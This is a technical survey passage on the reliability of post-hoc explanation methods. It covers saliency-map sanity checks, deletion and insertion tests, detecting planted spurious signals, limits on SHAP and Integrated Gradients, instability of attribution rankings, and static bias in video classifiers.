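Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the random-weights test can fail a tool whose maps are correct. In a picture of a handwritten digit, a random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, while a trained network responds to it because it determines the label. The correct maps for the two networks are then much the same, so comparing them reveals nothing about the tool. Many ImageNet photographs raise the same problem because they show one object in the centre.

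They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on only part of the picture. For one task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some pictures of digits. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, each with 99% accuracy. For another task, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. In both tasks, the plain gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted the relevant object for the trained network. With a random network, both methods highlighted both halves of the joined photographs.

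So Guided Backprop can depend on what a network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld support this with example maps, not similarity scores, and they accept that Guided Backprop hardly changes on ordinary digits. The two papers are compatible. On an ordinary picture of a single object, a Guided Backprop map still looks about the same whether or not the network has learned anything. But if the result depends on the pictures, the test cannot be used to rank tools in general.

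How much a saliency map depends on the model's weights also varies with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested four saliency tools on three detectors, which are networks that draw boxes around objects. The researchers randomized the weights and scored by eye how much the maps changed, using 15 detections. All four tools scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, Integrated Gradients scored 5 and Guided Backprop only 1. Guided Backprop did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that detector has no ReLUs. The tool's special rule applies only to ReLUs, so without them it computes the plain gradient.

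### Maps for rival classes

A tool's maps can depend on the network's weights and still be the same for every class. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) compared the maps for a network's top two classes for the same photograph, measuring the overlap between the 5% of pixels with the highest values in each map. A tool passed on a given network if the median overlap was significantly below 50%, a far more lenient threshold than the roughly 5% that two random selections of that size would share.

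Grad-CAM passed the test on only one of four ImageNet networks, DenseNet, and none of four popular Grad-CAM variants passed on all four networks. On two networks Grad-CAM's p-value was 1, which in this one-sided test means that the overlap was typically well above half. The DenseNet result depended on the layer used to compute the maps. Williamson and colleagues had used the last convolutional layer, and when they switched to a normalisation layer closer to the output, Grad-CAM and three of its variants failed on DenseNet too.

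Saliency maps for two classes can overlap without either being wrong. For example, the evidence for both tiger shark and great white shark may lie in the same fin, and a map that highlights the fin would then be faithful to both scores. But it wouldn't explain why the network chose one shark over the other.

Williamson and colleagues' tool, CASE, tries to answer that question by removing what a class shares with similar classes. It takes the gradient of the class score at an inner layer and subtracts the part that lies along the average gradient for the three classes the network most often confuses with that class. Suppose the layer has one number for a dog's snout and one for blue eyes. If the gradient for "husky" is (3, 1) and the average for rival breeds is (2, 0), the part along the rivals' direction is (3, 0). Subtracting it removes the snout and leaves (0, 1), the contribution of the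 blue eyes.

CASE passed the test on all four networks. But the features that separate two classes are not always those that affect the score most. On the VGG network, covering the 5% of pixels that CASE ranked highest lowered the network's confidence by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.15 for two of the Grad-CAM variants.

### Scoring maps by deletion and insertion

Covering pixels in this way is the usual test of a map's faithfulness. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the two standard versions. Deletion replaces pixels with a baseline value, starting with the most important, and plots the class score as more pixels are replaced. The score should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from the baseline image and restores the most important pixels first. The score should then rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

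Another common check is whether the heatmap falls on the object that people labelled. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that this check penalises a faithful map whenever the network relies on the surroundings. For instance, the heatmap that highlights the orange chopping board would score badly because it misses the carrot. Deletion and insertion avoid this problem because they use the network's own output.

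Deletion tests require a baseline to replace the removed pixels, and the choice of baseline can decide which attribution method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 methods on one ImageNet network and found that their deletion ranking changed with the baseline. They also prove that this happens even for linear models. If deletion sets pixels to zero, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input are among the methods that get the best possible score. If it adds uniform random noise, the best are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

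The correct ranking of pixels can depend on how the test changes them. Suppose a model takes two pixels and computes the score x1 + 3·x2, and the input is (4, 1). Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the score by 4, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 3, so the best map ranks the first pixel higher. If the test instead darkens each pixel by 1, the drops are 1 and 3, so the best map ranks the second pixel higher.

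Picard and colleagues found that insertion gave steadier rankings across 11 baselines, but for a bad reason, since about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data. A map can score well on these images by quickly restoring enough of the photograph to make it resemble the training data, without necessarily finding what mattered in the original. None of the existing baselines they tried removed the information in a region without also making the image unnatural.

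The problem is just as serious in medicine. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested maps for a network that classifies breast MRI scans. Blacking out patches in random order gave an area under the deletion curve of 0.355. Following the order given by class-specific saliency maps gave areas between 0.346 and 0.358, so the test could barely distinguish any saliency tool from chance.

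They then removed patches by leaving them out of the network's computation, which is possible because the network is a transformer and processes an image as a set of patches. Random order now scored 0.512, while the best two tools, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, both scored 0.336. This is good evidence that both tools rank patches better than chance. But their maps differed noticeably for scans without a lesion, so a good deletion score does not identify one correct map.

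The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) finds that four other faithfulness tests, including deletion and insertion, rank the same tools differently, so these tests do not settle the question.

Deletion and insertion also don't test whether a map separates rival classes. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the question "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" For the second question, they measure the gap between the two class scores as the highlighted pixels are removed. They add three similar measures for groups of classes, such as cars versus trucks.

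Iterated Integrated Attributions, which three of the paper's four authors had helped develop, was the best tool on all four measures. It came only third on an older measure of the same kind, and Elisha and colleagues take this as a sign that the older measure is flawed. They may be right, but such a dispute is hard to settle without a network whose correct map is known in advance.

### Looking for a fault that nobody suspects

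Researchers can test saliency maps on a network in which they have planted a fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They tested one of the main recommended uses of the maps, which is to discover that a network relies on a spurious signal, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. In a well-known demonstration, researchers used LIME to show that a network was recognising wolves by the snow behind them. The snow is much easier to notice in a heatmap if one already suspects it. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image.

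Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays sorted by age group, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of a single class. To check that a network had come to rely on this signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured the share that switched to the planted class, which they call the spurious score. A network counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

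They then compared pairs of heatmaps using SSIM. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The ideal map in the table marks only the tag. The first three columns of results give the range for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and the last gives the range for Guided Backprop across the three sets of images.

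| Comparison of maps, tag experiment | Hands | Knees | Dogs | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal: spurious network and ideal map, tag in image | 0.65–0.67 | 0.47–0.51 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Unknown signal: spurious and normal network, no tag in image | 0.35–0.39 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.39–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |
| False alarm: normal and spurious network, tag in image | 0.51–0.55 | 0.45–0.47 | 0.59–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 |
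| False alarm: normal network and ideal map, tag in image | 0.46–0.56 | 0.41–0.48 | 0.73–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 |

A high number is good in the first row and bad in the others. The first row shows that the tools can highlight a tag that is in the image and that the network relies on. But the numbers in the last row are nearly as high, and about the same for the dogs. The maps also highlighted the tag for networks that did not use it, so a user who sees a bright tag can't conclude that the network depends on it.

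The second row matches the engineer's situation, since none of the images contains the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not expose the fault. On their own scale, however, most of these values indicate weak similarity, so the maps for the two networks did differ. The engineer could make little use of that difference, because she has no normal network for comparison and an unusual heatmap of a knee gives her no reason to suspect a hospital tag.

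All the heatmap tools had trouble detecting the blurred background, even in images that contained it. TCAV, which tests a concept chosen by the user, detected the tag and the stripes when given them as concepts, but not the blur. When the concepts didn't include the planted signal, TCAV's results for spurious and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps.

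About 200 people then used the explanations to judge a dog-breed classifier. Half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and left the other group uninformed. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
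|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the signals and used TCAV rejected the spurious model, and Adebayo and colleagues stress that no explanation led uninformed users to reject it. Still, uninformed users of SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious model 3 and the normal one 4, while those without an explanation rated both 4. These explanations made people more hesitant about the spurious model, but not enough to stop them from using it. The influential training images also lowered the rating of the normal model, so they did not help people tell the two apart.

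A heatmap of a test image also cannot show a cause that appears only in the training images, however well it is made. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that misclassified a sheep as a cow because of a red patch planted in the training images. The photograph of the sheep had no patch, so Grad-CAM could not highlight it. The patch showed up only when the researchers traced the prediction back to the most influential training image and mapped which of its pixels mattered.

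*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students to rate whether gradient maps gave them enough information to understand a model's decision and whether the maps made them trust it. These ratings are hard to interpret as evidence that the maps are useful, because trust can be misplaced. Williamson and colleagues cite an earlier study, HIVE, in which visual explanations could increase people's trust even when the model was wrong.

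In the other study, from *DEXTER* (2025), 100 people judged how well generated pictures matched what a classifier relied on. These pictures represent a whole class rather than any one photograph. For "dog sled", none of the classifier's five most important features included a sled, the kind of fault a user might notice without having suspected it. But the participants did not have to decide whether an unfamiliar model was safe to use.

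### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the faults the 2022 study found in explanations are limits of its measures. They invented a perfect heatmap tool and a useless one, which outputs noise. For a normal network, the perfect tool highlights the shape the network has to classify. For a spurious network, it highlights the planted stripe if the image has one. If there is no stripe, it highlights the place where the stripe would be in images of the planted class, and the shape in images of other classes. The perfect tool scored 1.000 for known signals, 0.991 for unknown signals and 0.990 for false alarms. The useless tool scored 0.965, 0.996 and 0.996. Because these measures barely distinguish the perfect tool from noise, they can't support firm conclusions about real tools.

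Their alternative is to train a second network to classify explanations by whether they came from a spurious or a normal model. The second network's accuracy is the explanation tool's score, and 0.5 means the explanation contains no usable information. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models. They trained the second network on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. The images were simple computer-generated shapes, and the signal was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole picture.

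On dSprites, a set of images of flat shapes, the second network classified 72% to 83% of the Integrated Gradients heatmaps correctly. On 3dshapes, a set of images of rendered solid objects, it classified 99% to 100% correctly. Its accuracy on 3dshapes was about the same for images that lacked the signal and came from outside the class where the researchers had planted it. Cardozo and colleagues found nothing obvious in these heatmaps that a person would recognise as a sign of a fault.

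Ranking the training images by influence also beat chance, at 68% to 89%, as did a method based on concepts in the network's inner layers, at 57% to 74%. Training on spurious signals had evidently affected how the models treated unrelated images.

This corrects the claim that heatmaps contain no sign of an unknown signal. It does less to help the engineer, because the second network was trained on 140 models already labeled as spurious or normal, with the same signal it was later tested on. An engineer who had such a collection would already know the signal. The results also come from toy images, and a hospital's X-ray models may differ from one another for many reasons besides a single planted stripe.

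### Pooling many maps into a table

People could miss a fault because they look at too few maps. A watermark that appears in one photograph out of six, in a different corner each time, is easy to overlook. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) proposes the Segment Attribution Table, which combines the maps for many photographs. A separate network divides each photograph into named segments, such as "eyes" or "mane". The method averages the attributions of the pixels in each segment and ranks the segments by the size of these averages. It then pools the results into one ranking for a whole class, in which a watermark counts as the same segment wherever it appears.

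To test this, they trained networks to tell horses from zebras after adding watermarks to some of the zebra photographs. The watermark stood out clearly in the table once 15% of the zebra photographs had one, but accuracy on test photographs with and without watermarks stayed fairly similar until the share passed 25%. At that point the gap was 3.6 percentage points, and it grew to 50 as the share rose further. A network that calls a photograph a zebra only if it has a watermark would have the same 50-point gap.

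The warning was possible because Hinns and Martens had included "watermark" in their list of segment names. They started with twelve names that ChatGPT had suggested and they had edited, then replaced "neck" with "watermark" for this experiment. Every photograph used to produce the table also contained a watermark. The experiment therefore shows that the table is a sensitive way to measure reliance on a signal the user already suspects.

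A second experiment comes closer to the case where the fault isn't known in advance. In a set of action photographs, almost all the training images of climbing show a rock wall, and those of diving are underwater. Anyone naming the contents of these pictures would list "rock" and "water" without suspecting a fault. Hinns and Martens made separate tables for climbing, diving and fishing, first for a network trained on the biased photographs and then for one trained on a more varied set. "Person" was the most influential segment in only one of the six tables. The rock and water segments were generally less important in the second network, as they should be.

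Reliance on a blurred background would be harder to detect. The segmentation network might well mark out the background, and the table might rank it first, but the row would be labelled only "background", which wouldn't show that the blur was what mattered.

### Where, but not what

A single heatmap can pass every test of faithfulness and still not show whether the network is using the colour, texture or shape of the highlighted region. If a map for "knife" highlights the blade, the network may be responding to the blade's outline or to its shine. The map doesn't distinguish between the two, but testing the network on a copper knife would. Hinns and Martens likewise describe saliency maps as showing which pixels are influential without showing what they represent.

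Even the location a saliency map highlights depends on what the user wants to explain. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small region that preserves a network's output when blurred and distorted copies of the image replace the rest. The region changed when the method preserved the network's internal summary of the image instead of its score for a class. It also often differed between networks for the same photograph. A gradient map instead measures the output's sensitivity to each pixel, and a pixel can have a large gradient even when the same information is available elsewhere in the image.

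*ConEx* (2026) tries to identify what the model uses within a region by connecting parts of a heatmap to named concepts, which it derives from attributes that a language model suggests for each class. On an ImageNet network, combining it with Grad-CAM improved the deletion score from 12.68 to 8.92, where lower is better. This means the combination located influential pixels better, but the score doesn't test whether the concept names are right. Deleting a region removes its colour, texture and shape together, so the score would be the same whichever of them was named.

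A saliency map also doesn't show how the network combined the features it detected. Suppose k and c are 1 when a knife and a carrot are visible and 0 when they are not. One network computes k × c, which requires both objects, and another computes (k + c)/2, which gives 0.5 for either object alone. Both networks output 1 for a photograph that shows both objects. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and SHAP attribute 0.5 to the knife and 0.5 to the carrot in both networks, so the heatmaps can be identical. Removing the carrot lowers the first network's score to 0 and the second's to 0.5.

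## Can an importance score tell you how the output would change?

Attribution scores do not reliably predict how the output would change if an input changed, though people often use them this way. A positive score does not guarantee that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not guarantee that the feature makes no difference, even when the tool has calculated its scores exactly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare the input with a baseline that may be far away from it, whereas questions about change usually concern nearby inputs.

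Suppose a loan model is linear and each extra pound of income adds to the score. An applicant who earns less than average gets a negative attribution for income, even though earning more would raise the score. Someone who knows the model is linear can recover the slope by dividing the attribution by the difference between the applicant's income and the average, but this doesn't work for a curved function.

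### A negative score on a rising curve

Take a model with one input that computes f(x) = x² − x. The input is x = 1, and the baseline consists of two values, 0.8 and −0.8, which are equally likely. With only one feature, completeness alone fixes the attribution. It must equal the output minus the average output on the baseline:

- f(1) = 0
- f(0.8) = −0.16 and f(−0.8) = 1.44, which average 0.64
- attribution = 0 − 0.64 = −0.64

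SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give this answer. But the slope of the function is 2x − 1, which is +1 at x = 1. Raising x to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11, and lowering it to 0.9 lowers the output to −0.09. A user who wanted a higher output and lowered x because the score was negative would move x the wrong way. The score is negative only because the output at −0.8 is high, which doesn't show how the output changes near 1.

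If we change the model below 0.8 so that it outputs −1.84 at −0.8 instead of 1.44, the average on the baseline becomes −1 and the attribution becomes +1, although the model is unchanged near x = 1. We could give this input any attribution by changing the output at −0.8.

### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues turned this observation into a general result. They treat the user's question as a statistical test between two hypotheses about a model, for example that its output rises or falls as a certain feature increases near the input. The user sees only the attributions and chooses between the hypotheses, possibly with some randomness. Specificity is the probability of concluding "rises" when the output rises, and sensitivity is the probability of concluding "falls" when it falls. Each is the worst-case probability across all models that fit the corresponding hypothesis.

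Someone who ignores the attributions and says "falls" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The two add up to 1 for any such guesser. According to the theorem, no test based on a complete and linear attribution can do better:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

"Linear" here means splitting by feature, the first of the two senses described earlier. The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature varies continuously around the input and some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. A single training row with a different enough value satisfies the baseline condition. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave as either hypothesis requires near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks can represent any continuous function made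 of straight pieces.

The proof uses two models that differ in exactly the way the user wants to test but have the same attribution. One model is x² − x, which rises at x = 1 and has an attribution of −0.64 there. The other is 1 − x between 0.8 and 1.1, so it falls at x = 1 and outputs 0.2 at 0.8. If it bends below 0.8 and outputs 1.08 at −0.8, the average of its outputs at these two baseline points is 0.64, the same as the first model's, and its attribution is also −0.64. Any rule that uses only the attribution must treat the two models alike. If the rule outputs "falls" with probability p, it is right about the falling model with probability p and about the rising one with probability 1 − p, so the two probabilities of being right add up to 1.

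For a model with many features, Bilodeau and colleagues construct functions that depend only on the feature being scored. Linearity then reduces the problem to one feature, and completeness determines that feature's score.

This construction does not affect the gradient, which does not depend on the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient can always distinguish a feature the output is sensitive to from one it is not. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail at this however small the changes are. For larger changes, the gradient can fail too. It was zero for both smoke detectors when the alarm was at full volume, even though clearing the air at both would have silenced the alarm.

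If a patient's attribution depends on a distant baseline, it may reflect a factor's average effect across the population. This could mislead doctors about a group of patients whom the factor affects differently. *VARSHAP* (2025) describes this problem and proposes a more local attribution based on variance.

A score of zero also doesn't guarantee that changing a feature would leave the output unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as showing that eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival result. But suppose one criterion raises the result by 0.1 when a second criterion is in force and lowers it by 0.1 when the second is not. Its Shapley value is zero, but dropping it would change the result in either case.

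### Is this only a worst case?

Under the theorem, a single contrived model is enough to make a test count as a failure. An engineer could reasonably object that no trained network looks like the bent functions in the proof.

Bilodeau and colleagues reply with a result about averages. They consider functions of the form axⁿ − x at x = 1, with *a* drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. They state that if the baseline average of xⁿ lies between 0.5 and 1, the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope for between 25% and 50% of these functions. Their proof also requires the baseline values to average zero, a condition the statement omits.

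The baseline of ±0.8 satisfies that condition. With n = 2, the slope is positive when *a* is above 0.5, but the attribution is positive only when *a* is above 2.78. About 31% of draws fall between these values and get the wrong sign. A fixed baseline of 0.9 satisfies the published condition but not the missing one. The attribution then turns positive at 0.53, close to where the slope does, and only about 1% of draws get the wrong sign. So wrong signs can be common even for very simple curves, but their frequency depends heavily on the baseline.

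Their experiments are better evidence about networks that people actually train. They used five tabular datasets (the origin of wines, credit approvals, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three datasets of small images (handwritten digits, clothes and everyday objects). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and computed attributions for 20 test inputs.

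One task was recourse, finding a change to the input that would improve the outcome. For each feature, the researchers made 20 copies of the input with the feature moved up or down by as much as 10% of its range, and checked which direction gave the higher average output. They then tested whether the attribution predicted that direction. The other task was to detect whether the output was sensitive to a feature at all, which matters when the feature might be a spurious signal. A feature counted as influential if moving it changed the output more than in 80% of comparison cases. Here they tested whether the size of the attribution predicted influence. They tried 40 cut-offs in both tasks, so a poor choice of cut-off cannot explain the results.

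SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On some of the tabular datasets, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better, though they also failed in many cases. On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough that the slope at one point is a good predictor of how the output changes nearby.

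The image results are less relevant to how people use heatmaps, because each pixel counted as a separate feature and few users want to know what would happen if one pixel became slightly brighter. An attribution might do better for a whole patch. The results on tables are harder to dismiss, because a refused applicant would want to know whether to raise or lower the value in a column.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, identify what a user must know about a model for its explanations to be useful. They begin with all the functions that the user considers possible, given the type of model and its prediction for one input. An explanation is informative if it narrows down what those functions could predict on a random sample of other inputs. SHAP scores are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, because they rule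 out some trees but leave the same patterns of predictions possible. They become informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but become informative if the user knows that its slope and curvature are low.

The engineer is therefore partly right. The gradients of a smooth network may well be a good guide to its behaviour, but the attribution contains no evidence that the network is smooth, so the user has to establish that separately. Günther and colleagues suggest supplying such information, for example about the model's robustness, with the explanation. They accept that uninformative explanations may do little harm in debugging, but they are concerned about legal and safety-critical uses, where people expect to be able to rely on an explanation.

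### Running the model again

A user who wants to know how the output would change can change the input and run the model. For x² − x, two runs at 0.9 and 1.1 show that the output is rising. An applicant who asks whether an extra £5,000 of income would have been enough needs only one run.

Establishing that no change within a range would matter takes more runs, and the user must know a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the question is whether raising a pixel by up to 0.05 could ever raise the output by 0.01, and the output never changes faster than the pixel does. If the output does rise by 0.01 at some point, it must be above its starting level for a distance of at least 0.01 next to that point, which is a fifth of the range. A run at a random value in the range therefore has at least a 20% chance of showing a rise, and the chance that at least one of 11 such runs shows it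 is more than 90%. If the pixel has no effect, no run will falsely show a rise.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that answering the same question about ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs. Their formula holds only if the largest rise is well inside the range. If it occurs in a corner, with all ten pixels at their maximum, perhaps only one random input in ten million will reveal it, and random search then needs about 22 million runs to give the guarantee. Such spikes may be rare in practice.

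It also matters which rows you try. Many loan tables contain both income and the ratio of debt to income. If you raise income by 10% and leave the ratio alone, the new row describes someone whose debts have also risen by 10%, which is probably not the change the applicant is asking about.

### Rows that could not exist

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that marginal SHAP, which fills in missing columns with values from other rows, often creates rows that could never occur. The model was not trained on such rows, so its outputs for them may be unreliable, yet those outputs still count towards the attribution.

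The two smoke detectors illustrate the problem. Suppose again that both read 0 half the time and both read 1 the other half. The three models below then give the same output for every row that ever occurs, and differ only on impossible rows such as (0, 1). These are their SHAP values at (1, 1):

| Model | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| x2 | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
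| x1 × x2 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The marginal scores depend entirely on how each model treats rows that nobody will ever see. Günther and colleagues note that someone who controls a model can also deliberately build it so that explanation tools produce misleading explanations of it.

Researchers disagree about whether to prefer marginal or conditional SHAP. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional SHAP, says that the marginal version leads to wrong conclusions when columns are highly dependent. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) says that the marginal version inflates the importance of correlated columns. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) uses only marginal values and cites an argument in their favour, that they correspond to setting a feature to a chosen value and leaving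 the others unchanged.

The semiparametric paper resolves much of this by separating two questions. Conditional values are suited to finding which columns carry information about the prediction in real data, and marginal values to finding what happens when one column is changed by itself. Marginal values are therefore more relevant to predicting a change in the output, but they are also the ones the theorem applies to. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for conditional values but have not proved it.

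Conditional SHAP also has a practical drawback because it requires estimating how the columns depend on one another. According to the semiparametric paper, neither of two packages that compute conditional importances reports confidence intervals with established guarantees. *RelShap* (2026) describes a compromise in which a separate classifier rejects unrealistic rows, but the explanation then depends on how good that classifier is.

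Users may not notice any of this. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, analysts judged several versions of SHAP and gave the highest clarity rating to the one that draws each missing column independently of all the others, although this produces even more impossible rows.

### The same data, a different ranking

Real tables seldom contain exact copies of a column, but strongly correlated columns cause a similar problem. Models that rely on different columns can fit the data about equally well, and retraining alone may change which columns the model relies on.

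*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do. It is stable if it stays the same for every model the training procedure might produce. It is complete if it orders every pair of features. This sense of completeness is unrelated to whether attributions add up to the output.

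The proof is short. Suppose income scores higher than the debt ratio in one model and lower in another. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say income above the debt ratio. A stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second model.

Put this way, the theorem is close to a truism, since no single ranking can agree with two models that disagree. The important question is whether good models disagree, which the paper's experiments address. The earlier theorem about guessing is different because it concerns a single model. Caraker and colleagues wrongly describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, when SHAP has both.

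Most of Caraker and colleagues' experiments use XGBoost, a program that builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors that remain. If two columns carry the same signal, the column that the first tree uses accounts for much of it, and later trees gain less from using the other. Each tree trains on a random sample of the rows, so chance can decide which column the first tree uses. Caraker and colleagues expect less of an imbalance in a random forest, whose trees train independently, because the two columns' shares even out as the number of trees grows.

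They trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets, then ranked the columns in each model by the average size of their SHAP values. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated columns appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. A dataset needed only one such pair to count, so this does not mean that 68% of rankings are unreliable. Datasets with many columns also have more pairs that could be unstable. Of the 43 datasets with at least 20 columns, 40 met this threshold, compared with 12 of the 34 with fewer columns.

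Correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In a table of breast tumour measurements, the largest perimeter and the largest area have a correlation of 0.98, and the order of their importance scores differed between 48% of pairs of models. Mean area and mean number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their order differed between only 2% of pairs of models because one clearly matters more than the other. In a table of 32,581 loans from Lending Club, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but Caraker and colleagues found no pairs of features with an unstable order.

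Some of the variation in such experiments could come from the explanation tool, because SHAP software often estimates its values from samples. To check this, they explained one neural network 20 times with different random background rows. With 50 background rows, 11% of pairs on the tumour data were unstable, compared with 87% when they trained 20 different networks, so most of the instability came from the models. Varying the data split also added instability. When each XGBoost model had its own split into training and test data, 37% of pairs were unstable, compared with 23% when the split was fixed.

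US law requires lenders to give the main reasons for refusing credit. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, the main reason would have depended on which model the lender used.

### Averaging over models

As a remedy, they propose training many models, usually 25, and averaging the size of each feature's SHAP values across them. Equally useful features then get nearly equal scores, and the analyst reports a tie. This trades completeness for stability. On artificial data, averaging reduced the rate at which correlated features swapped places from 16–19% to under 4%.

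Averaging 25 models is not always enough to settle the order of two features. In the tumour data, the order of perimeter and area still differed between 30% of the averages. The order stopped changing at 50 models, but this is weak evidence of stability because there were only 50 models in total, so only one average was possible. By the paper's formula, reducing the rate of disagreement to 5% for this pair would take about 120 models.

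Caraker and colleagues also argue that switching to conditional SHAP would not help when two correlated columns have equal effects. Their experiment does not settle this, because they acknowledge that the software they used does not compute conditional SHAP exactly.

Another approach is to measure and report instability. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) make small changes that should not matter, such as adding noise to the input, retraining the model or including the same temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. They measure the average distance Δ between the explanations before and after, and define reliability as 1/(1 + Δ). SHAP and Integrated Gradients often scored poorly. Measures of how strongly each column is associated with the output over the whole dataset scored higher, but they do not explain individual predictions. A tool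 that gave the same numbers for every input and every model would get a perfect score of 1, so a high score does not show that an explanation is faithful. Sengupta and colleagues intend the index to supplement tests of faithfulness.

The same caution applies to averaging over models. An average over 25 models describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which helps a scientist who wants to know which measurements predict cancer. But an applicant is turned down by one particular model, which may have relied almost entirely on salary even if salary and bonus are equally important on average. For debugging a model already in use, Caraker and colleagues recommend also reporting that model's own SHAP values, with a warning about which parts of the ranking are unstable.

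## What can post-hoc tools show about video models?

A video classifier can recognise an action from how single frames look, the order of the frames, or both, and a heatmap over the clip does not show which it used.

Suppose a network scores each frame separately for "knife visible" and averages the scores. In a four-frame clip, the knife moves across the worktop from left to right, and the scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, which average 0.8. The order of the frames doesn't affect the average, so the output is the same if someone shuffles them or plays them backwards. An occlusion map highlights the blade in every frame, so when the map plays as a video, a bright patch follows the knife across the picture. This looks as though the network is tracking the movement, but the patch moves only because the knife is in a different place in each frame.

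Such a network cannot distinguish "pushing something from left to right" from "pushing something from right to left". Both are classes in Something-Something V2, a collection of short clips of people handling objects. Researchers often use it to test whether a model understands movement.

### Reliance on still frames

*Static bias* usually means predicting an action from the background or objects instead of the movement (*Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, 2025). *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers painted the people out of clips from Kinetics400, a collection of videos in 400 action classes, and trained models on the remaining background. Many models still reached about 50% accuracy, compared with roughly 0.25% for guessing. Something-Something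 V2 is biased towards objects that appear often. *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (2022) measured static and dynamic information in networks' inner layers. Most of the networks were biased towards static information, and so were some datasets that people had assumed were about movement.

The simplest check is to shuffle the frames, which often barely lowers recent models' accuracy. In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 51 sets of multiple-choice questions about videos. With shuffled frames, the models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy on the full video.

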